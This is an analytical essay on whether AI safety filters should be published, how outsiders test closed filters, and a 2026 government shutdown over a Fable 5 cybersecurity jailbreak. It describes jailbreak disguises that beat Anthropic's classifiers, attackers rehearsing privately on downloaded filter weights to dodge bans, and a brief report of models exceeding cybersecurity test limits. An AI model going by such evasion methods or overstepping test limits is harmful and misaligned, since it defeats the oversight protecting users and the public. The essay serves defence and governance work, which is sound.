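Disclosure helps defenders only if they can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers borrowed their views on publication from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often favours the defence, and warn against assuming the same of AI research. They argue that whether disclosure favours the defence depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have made the discovery anyway. A software company can usually send its customers a patch, but if a published method makes it easier to imitate people's voices, no patch will protect everyone who answers a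 telephone.

Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research, and a filter that runs on a company's own servers falls somewhere between their two cases. Its mistakes are harder to fix than most software bugs because no single faulty line of code causes them. But once the company has a fix, it can protect every user at once, whereas many software customers put off installing patches for fear of breaking something that works. This favours telling the company about a jailbreak quickly, and perhaps telling the public after the company has had time to retrain the filter.

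A small classifier may take only a night to retrain, but the company also has to check that the new version hasn't started blocking harmless requests or letting through harmful ones that the old version caught. If other firms have downloaded the filter, each has to repeat those checks and install the new version, and some never will.

### Practising in private

Publication affects bans more than any other part of the defence. Suppose one in a thousand of an attacker's wordings gets past a filter, and the company bans an account after ten flagged attempts. Each account then gives the attacker about a 1% chance of success, so the attacker needs about a hundred accounts on average. Getting that many is a nuisance if each account requires only an email address, but expensive and risky if each requires a different person's passport.

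An attacker with a copy of the filter can test wordings privately, where the company can't see the failed attempts, and then open a single account to use the wording that worked. Publishing the weights would therefore weaken bans and identity checks as well as the filter itself. Anderson's model leaves this out because it assumes that an attacker loses only time on a failed attempt. The company's power to ban people is a reason to keep the weights of such a filter closed, and a better one than a general belief in secrecy.

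Publishing a classifier would do less harm if the system relied more on other layers of defence. An attacker couldn't use a copy of the classifier to tell whether the main model would refuse a request, or whether an account review would catch it later. Some classifiers read the main model's activations, as OpenAI's do for higher-risk uses of Astra. Outsiders couldn't run these without the main model's weights, so publishing them would do little for attackers or honest testers.

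Honest testers gain a lot from a filter they can run themselves. Because its testers could see the scores and try other settings, *SEA-SafeguardBench* could show that the usual threshold was wrong for two released classifiers. Someone who saw only which prompts a company blocked would have struggled to tell a bad threshold from a bad classifier. A company can give similar access under contract to testers it appoints, which gives the public some of the benefit without giving every attacker a copy.

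### Filters that anyone can download

In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, an early filter of this kind built on its Llama language models. It published the trained weights, so developers could put the filter around any model, choose their own threshold and retrain it. Attackers could also use the weights to practise getting past the filter.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, separates the filter from its rules. The developer writes a policy in ordinary language and gives it to the model with the content to judge. The model then reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. OpenAI published the weights after months of work with ROOST, an organisation that builds free online-safety tools. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI said it wanted feedback from researchers and safety workers. It recommended the model for subtle subjects that small classifiers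 handle badly, and for developers with too few examples to train their own classifier.

OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard on an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it did not release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI trained the tool by rewarding it for applying written policies consistently. Because Safety Reasoner works from a written policy, OpenAI can change the rules faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches a new model under stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns how people use the model.

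If any part of a filter resembles a cipher's key, it is a policy that the company can replace quickly. The resemblance is limited, because the new policy will still forbid much the same things. Safety Reasoner, which is private, may also share some weaknesses with the public gpt-oss-safeguard. If it does, attackers could practise on the public model. How much that would help depends on how similar the two models are, and outsiders can't compare them.

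The accuracy of gpt-oss-safeguard depends on the policy that the developer writes, so no single figure can be used to predict it. OpenAI acknowledges that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and reasoning takes more time and computing power. The safety metrics in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* measure the model's behaviour as a chatbot rather than its accuracy at applying a policy. OpenAI advises against using the model as a chatbot but tested that use because it can't prevent it once people have downloaded the weights. Developers who want to know the error rate on a particular policy have to measure it themselves, which they can do because the weights are available to download.

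OpenAI also has a general moderation model that developers can query for free but can't download. They see its scores, so they can measure its mistakes on their own material. An attacker can practise on it too, but only by sending each attempt to OpenAI.

### The child-abuse image classifier

In November 2026 OpenAI took a different approach with a classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), publishing detailed results but restricting who could use it. Platforms already use hash matching, which compares an uploaded image with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but that can't find new ones. The classifier estimates whether an uncatalogued image shows abuse, and separately flags images that may be AI-generated. Approved organisations use it free through OpenAI's API but don't receive the weights.

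ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that, because the material is so sensitive, an organisation must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, before it can be approved. ROOST's free software, Coop, provides both, so the rule need not exclude small companies that can't afford to build their own system. Vetting also makes it harder for an offender to check privately whether the classifier would flag an image.

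Before this release, buyers could learn very little about such tools. Some vendors train on real abuse images, and others combine substitute signals such as a person's apparent age, which can fail when the child's face isn't visible. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* points out that a safety engineer typically couldn't find out which method a vendor used, let alone how often it missed AI-generated images. That secrecy could also help attackers, since platforms that don't know a tool's weak spots can't send the doubtful cases to human reviewers.

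On the day of the release, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document that describes how a model works and performs. According to ROOST, this is the first model card for any CSAM classifier. It covers the classifier's architecture, categories and training, and gives results by age, race and sex. For the training, the National Center gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases.

The most troubling result is a racial gap in detection. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It missed 38.7% of the images in the first group, about two and a half to four times the rate for the others. The classifier also did worse on images of the youngest children,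 and OpenAI had not tested it on video.

Other figures look better but measure different things. OpenAI estimated that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many that showed abuse. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse, and reviewers would see far fewer innocent pictures. Newsroom America also gives results from three early partners. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, and at invideo AI one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. Only SafetyKit's figure indicates how much the classifier misses, and it covers only drawings and animations.

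The card also explains why test results can mislead a platform. Abuse is much rarer among real uploads than in a test set, so a larger share of flags is wrong, as in the earlier example of a million security requests. If a classifier caught 90% of abuse images and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, nearly all its flags would be correct when half the images showed abuse, but only about 8% would be correct when one in 10,000 did. A platform that used the test results to decide how many reviewers it needed would hire far too few.

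Publishing the racial gap helps defenders and probably gives offenders little they can use. A platform can send more borderline images to human reviewers, suppliers of training data can look for what is missing, and customers can ask other vendors for the same figures. Rodriguez and colleagues cite evidence that greater transparency reduced racial bias elsewhere in image recognition. They also warn against concluding that OpenAI's tool is worse than competitors' tools, because the competitors publish no model cards.

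Nobody had published first, perhaps because a company that reports its failures invites criticism and possibly lawsuits, and looks worse than one that says nothing. ROOST calls this a "tragedy of first movers", made worse by the difficulty of testing and the legal limits on handling the images.

Those legal limits also reduce what openness can achieve. Possessing abuse images is a crime in most countries, so almost nobody outside the few organisations allowed to hold them could lawfully assemble a test set, even with the classifier's weights. Publishing the weights would therefore do little for most honest researchers, while letting offenders practise evading the classifier. The public depends on results from those few organisations, and for this classifier the results by race come from OpenAI's own evaluation. In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent tests of all such tools, and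 ROOST has started research into their accuracy, led by the scientist Rebecca Portnoff.

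## Outside testing of closed filters

A company can keep its filter closed and still let other people test it. Members of the public can attack it through the chat window, invited testers can see some of what the company's staff see, and a regulator may have a legal right to demand documents. People with more access can find faults that nobody could find from the chat window, but the public has to take more of their conclusions on trust.

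### Public challenges and bounties

In a public challenge, a company invites strangers to break its filter and pays those who succeed. Anthropic held one in February 2025 for its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it had trained on artificial examples generated from written rules. The rules allowed help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly.

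Anthropic had already run a smaller bounty on a prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic revised it and opened the new version to everyone for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. This time 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours. Four of them got past all eight questions, and one of the four used what Anthropic counts as a universal jailbreak.

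The classifiers looked stronger in an automated test. According to MediaPost, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts by machine and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without the classifiers, 86% of the prompts worked, compared with 4.4% with them. This is compatible with the challenge result because people can change their approach when a prompt fails, while the automated test used prompts written in advance. The automated figure is useful for comparing versions of a filter, but the challenge is better evidence of what a determined attacker can do.

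Anthropic's testers later made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours of testing on the final version of the successor system, and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic calls this the lowest rate of any technique it has evaluated. The successor is probably an improvement, but at the older design's rate of 13 in 695,000, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

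The number of successful attacks is also a poor measure of how much they help an attacker. Some jailbreaks that worked on the first classifiers hid a harmful question in pieces across a codebase, and others had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Such disguises get past the filter but also make the model's answers worse. With some of them, the model's score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond fell from 74% to 32%. Other disguises reduced the model's performance less, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ones that preserve more of its ability.

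Anthropic has since run a bounty on Fable 5 too, in which attackers spent over 1,000 hours. These hours are hard to compare with those of 2025, because an hour of skilled work with automated tools may achieve as much as many hours of typing by an amateur. A bounty also attracts people who want the prize money, but someone who could sell a jailbreak to criminals for more, or who wants to use it, has little reason to report it.

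Challenges and bounties count only the harmful answers that get through, so a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score. They also usually let participants fail as often as they like, which makes the company's defences look weaker than they are, because an ordinary attacker might lose an account after a few flagged attempts. The choice of questions can make the defences look stronger than they are, since a filter may do well on eight questions about chemical weapons and badly on a subject that nobody included.

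### Testing a filter against its published rules

Outsiders can test for false positives without an invitation if they know what the filter is supposed to allow. In July 2026, Anthropic published a list of cybersecurity uses that makes this possible for Fable 5. Anthropic classes debugging, analysing logs and taking malware apart to see how it works as benign, and says blocks of such requests are probably false positives. A researcher could write 500 such requests and count the blocks. If the filter blocked 15, the block rate for requests like these would be about 3%, with a margin of error from roughly 2% to 5%.

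The list is much less useful for checking the other categories. Fable 5's filter should block everything in the prohibited category, including antivirus evasion techniques that defenders also use regularly, but a researcher has to send prohibited requests to test this. In the low-risk category, the filter allows some requests and blocks others, so almost any result would be consistent with the rules.

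Anthropic wants to let Fable 5 find software flaws only if other widely available models can find them too. The same request can therefore move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one when a competitor releases a better model. An outsider would have to try a blocked task on many other models to know whether the block was a mistake.

Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks alongside the list, so that companies and governments could describe a jailbreak's severity in the same terms. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level comes from scores on four axes:

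- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run code on other people's servers. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0. Under the rules, scoring stops there and the jailbreak is at level 0, regardless of the other three axes.

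Anthropic also imagines the same jailbreak in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw. By its definitions, the capability gain would be at or near the maximum. Breadth would be 0 if the technique found only Log4Shell, and higher if it also found other flaws. Ease of weaponization would be high if an amateur could repeat the technique and the model did most of the remaining work. Discoverability would be 0 if a trusted researcher had reported the technique and kept it confidential, and at its maximum if someone had posted it online. Anthropic adds up the scores to set the level, which it can then raise but not lower. It can do so, for instance, when a jailbreak reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software, as this one would have.

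The example shows that nobody can grade a jailbreak from the transcript alone, because the grade depends on what else was available at the time. This is sensible, since an answer that any scanner could give does little harm. But it also lets the company argue that an embarrassing jailbreak added nothing new. The discoverability axis could also cause friction with researchers, because publishing a jailbreak raises its score. Publication does increase the danger, but it may be the only way to get a slow company to act.

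Companies also evaluate their filters themselves. In October 2026 Anthropic described a self-assessment method that flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement between two automated systems, so it doesn't account for attacks that both miss.

A test of Anthropic's nuclear-weapons classifier has a different weakness. Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of weapons queries in artificial data with no false positives, and that 96.2% of its labels were right. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test conversations were about weapons. Almost no real conversations are, so the absence of false positives in the small harmless part of the test is weak evidence of how often the classifier would wrongly flag conversations from millions of ordinary users.

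### Testers whom the company appoints

An invited tester can also contribute knowledge that the company lacks. Anthropic's staff don't have the secrets needed to judge which nuclear questions are dangerous, but the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, has them. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the agency spent a year attacking Claude and drew up a list of signs of a worrying conversation. Anthropic used the list to train and test its nuclear classifier.

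Government institutes in the United States and Britain test models more broadly. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies, that it had given both institutes and several private testers early versions and final release candidates of its o3 model. But such access can depend on the company's goodwill. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Anthropic did not give the UK institute Mythos 5.1 before releasing it.

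In the autumn of 2026 both companies went further and let outside testers work in-house. Anthropic started in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, though it can require some redactions.

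Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company shows evidence to evaluators instead of publishing it because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to examine the evidence and tell the public their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish.

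OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, which it lists in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a limited task:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months.
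- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot in unusual detail. OpenAI approves each staff member who takes part and decides on each request for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report.

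Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

| Testers | What they may see | What they may publish | What the company may have removed |
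|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and non-public data | Risk assessments, without a company veto | Some sensitive information, though METR may say that this happened |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions of the model, training records and monitoring records from one training run | Its findings, possibly after a delay | Confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
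| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | One report, with nothing on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics think the company fell well short. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Conversations matter because employees can tell testers things they hadn't thought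 to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism but is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

Little of this new access concerns the filters that stop users from misusing a model. OpenAI's first assessments deal mostly with whether the model itself misbehaves during training and internal use, which may be the more serious danger. Six outsiders now work at Anthropic and four organisations at OpenAI, but that doesn't mean any of them is measuring how often a cybersecurity filter wrongly blocks a hospital's security team. The best outside evidence on misuse filters still comes from specialists such as SecureBio, whose tests of Astra's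 biology safeguards measured both kinds of error.

### What testers can find only from inside

People who attack a filter through the chat window can't find out which traffic never passes through it, and even a strong filter can't block anything in that traffic. Anthropic first put its biology classifiers on a released model in May 2025. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published that month with some details removed, argues that the safeguards met the company's standard for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any of the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers for training.

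The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* takes its details from Anthropic's later report. About 50,000 contractors had access without the filters and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable weapon makers that Anthropic plans for. A setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging, so nobody could have found a dangerous exchange later without going back to the raw transcripts.

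Thousands of hours of attacks on the public chatbot would not have revealed this, because the filter worked there. A tester would have needed a list of every route to the model and permission to check each one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, including whether a company's monitors cover every place where the model runs. The contractor platforms are an example, though Anthropic disclosed the gap itself.

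Internal evidence can also change an outsider's opinion of a defence that is in operation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed the internal version of Anthropic's August report. They agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

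Anthropic may not have meant to mislead anyone. A company might withhold examples of monitoring failures for security reasons, since they could show how to escape the monitoring, but leaving them out also makes the monitoring look better. The finding comes from one fairly light review of monitoring for the model's own misconduct, and the reviewers read about the monitoring without testing it. Still, the same reasons for secrecy apply to misuse filters, so the full version of a redacted report on a filter is probably somewhat less flattering.

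The reviewers in that case saw only the internal report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or stopped them from publishing it, but it removed nothing. METR had much better access for two assessments it published in November, but more of its evidence was redacted. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

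Better access for testers doesn't necessarily mean better evidence for the public, because testers who see more also see more that the company has reason to keep secret. METR was able to share its main conclusions and publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

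### Legal powers of inspection

All these arrangements are voluntary, so a company that dislikes a tester's conclusions can choose not to invite them back. A regulator with legal powers doesn't need the company's permission. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to enforce the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

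Martino Lena doubts that access alone is enough. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which lets them decide much of what counts as relevant or adequate. Some of their seemingly technical choices are judgements about which mistake to prefer. For instance, when Astra refused a task in a test of dangerous abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task. This was cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it, but the system card doesn't identify it as a judgement. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where companies make such judgements and to require an explanation for each one.

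Filters involve many judgements of this kind, including where to set the threshold, how wide to make the safety margin and which traffic to cover. A regulator who asked Anthropic in 2025 only for its classifier's error rates would have received good figures but learned nothing about the contractors.

California relies more on companies' own promises. Its advanced AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish frameworks describing how they manage severe risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies powers to verify the claims. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate them.

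How much the state can enforce depends on what companies have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Many promises contained phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the subject can't fully explain the low scores.

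SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promised to run a biology filter on all traffic, leaving out 50,000 contractors would clearly be a violation, but if it promised "appropriate" filters, it could argue that vetting the contractors was enough. The fines may even encourage companies to promise less and word their promises vaguely, to reduce the risk of a violation. Publishing the frameworks partly counters this, since customers and journalists can see which companies promise least.

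### Testing without permission

Companies will never permit some useful tests, particularly those likely to embarrass them. Researchers who run such tests anyway may fear a lawsuit, and they risk losing their accounts because companies' terms usually forbid attempts to get around safeguards. In March 2024, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if the researchers act in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

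The second promise may matter more in practice. A lawsuit against an academic would be rare and would look terrible, whereas an automated system can ban an account within minutes and end a study halfway through. But this promise is harder to keep, because an honest researcher looking for jailbreaks sends the same prompts as an attacker, who could also claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let universities or other trusted bodies decide who qualifies, but then the protection would depend on an identity check. That would leave out people without an institution, including amateurs, who find many jailbreaks.

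A company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors. The US Justice Department told its lawyers in 2022 not to charge people under the main federal computer-crime law for good-faith security research. It is less clear whether that policy covers someone who tests a filter for racial bias or excessive refusals, since neither is a security flaw in the usual sense.

Anthropic's HackerOne programme gives researchers an approved way to report cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. This removes some of the legal worry, but only for the problems Anthropic has asked about. A researcher testing whether Anthropic was still secretly weakening some answers, as it had at Fable 5's launch, would need separate protection.

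### Who checks the testers

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

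METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A captured evaluator would probably have left that out. But METR still lacks authority. Anthropic could end the arrangement after a critical report, and METR could only tell the public.

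Testers can also create risks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried to reach internal data in May through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but treated both incidents as near misses. In August OpenAI (2026) reported that models had gone beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two outside partners. Such tests sometimes use models with lowered safeguards, so a company that invites more testers also has more places to protect.

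Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Cotra argues that hardly anyone can tell a careful investigation from a lenient one if evaluators give only an overall verdict. She says that explaining their evidence and methods lets other scientists disagree with them and makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. The November redactions show how far a company can limit what evaluators publish. Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible, and admits that METR withheld its own prompts and code from an earlier investigation.

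Another approach is to set standards for the tests. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI, an organisation that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026. Its founding framework defines four levels of assurance for audits, so that readers could in principle tell a quick review from a deep one. MINT Research also describes tests that keep the questions secret from the developer. Google DeepMind staff say that in one such arrangement, Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. Keeping prompts secret would be valuable for testing filters, because a company that knows them can train its classifier to block only those prompts and not similar ones.

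Companies could also appoint two teams that don't talk to each other and publish how much their findings overlap. Suppose one team finds 20 jailbreaks, the other finds 15, and 6 are the same. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it found the same share of all the jailbreaks that exist, there are about 15 / 0.3 = 50. The teams have found 29 between them, so there are about 21 that neither has found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and seeing how many they catch again.

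The public would learn something about both the filter and the testers from three numbers, without seeing any jailbreaks. The estimate would probably be too low, because both teams will tend to find the easiest jailbreaks and so overlap more than they would by chance. The estimate also depends on the teams being independent, which is harder to arrange when many of the testers know each other.

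## The June 2026 order to cut off foreign users

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5's cybersecurity filter and found a way past it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department responded by barring foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not quickly tell which customers were foreign, so it took the model offline for everyone for more than two weeks.

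### From Amazon's report to the order

Anthropic had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Within two days of the release, Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities when its filter should have stopped it. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

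Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials sent Jassy to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak and said he was also concerned about the hacking abilities of every company's best models. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios.

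Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also cites officials who said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take the models down because of an unspecified national security threat. Both accounts could be true, but nobody can retrain and check a classifier in 90 minutes, so by that afternoon Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models.

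At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick let a first group regain access to Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the group consisted of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their filters, and to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks.

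### What the jailbreak gave an attacker

The government has said little about what it feared. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick's letter contained no details of the security concern. In calls with the company, officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not find out what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

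In Anthropic's tests of other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. If a Chinese model can find these flaws, blocking foreign users from Fable 5 does not keep that ability out of China.

Anthropic ran those tests itself, but at least one outsider who read Amazon's report came to a similar view. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, received the report from Anthropic and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings.

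The tests don't show what else the jailbreak could have done. The flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, and the same prompts might have worked on software whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find. The government's fear makes most sense if it had this possibility in mind. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. A more convincing test would have tried the technique on software with flaws that Mythos 5 can find but Opus 4.8 can't.

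Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had trained it to catch that technique, so the figure is weak evidence that the classifier would block new ones. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

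Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which can also find the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. A user who tries Amazon's technique can therefore still learn about them unless Opus 4.8 refuses. So the new classifier improves safety mainly if the technique could have drawn out something that only Fable 5 can do, though the classifier inconveniences programmers either way.

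### Whether the order was out of proportion

Amazon's researchers did find a fault in the filter, since Fable 5 did something that Anthropic had set the filter to block. Anthropic says the behaviour fell within its safety margin. A wide margin makes such disputes more likely, because a company that blocks many harmless tasks will have many harmless jailbreaks, and each can alarm an official who assumes that everything the filter blocks is dangerous.

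Companies and governments also had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. After the dispute, Anthropic drafted a severity scale with other companies. Amazon's finding would probably be at level 0 on that scale, because other models could do the same. But the rule behind that score is the argument Anthropic had made to the White House before it drafted the scale.

Even an agreed scale might not have changed the outcome. Anthropic told officials on the Friday that other models could match the jailbreak, but this did not persuade them. Herrera and Nolan describe several reasons for distrust, some of them first reported by The Washington Post. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecoms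 firm when the government asked, but the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over its refusal to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose.

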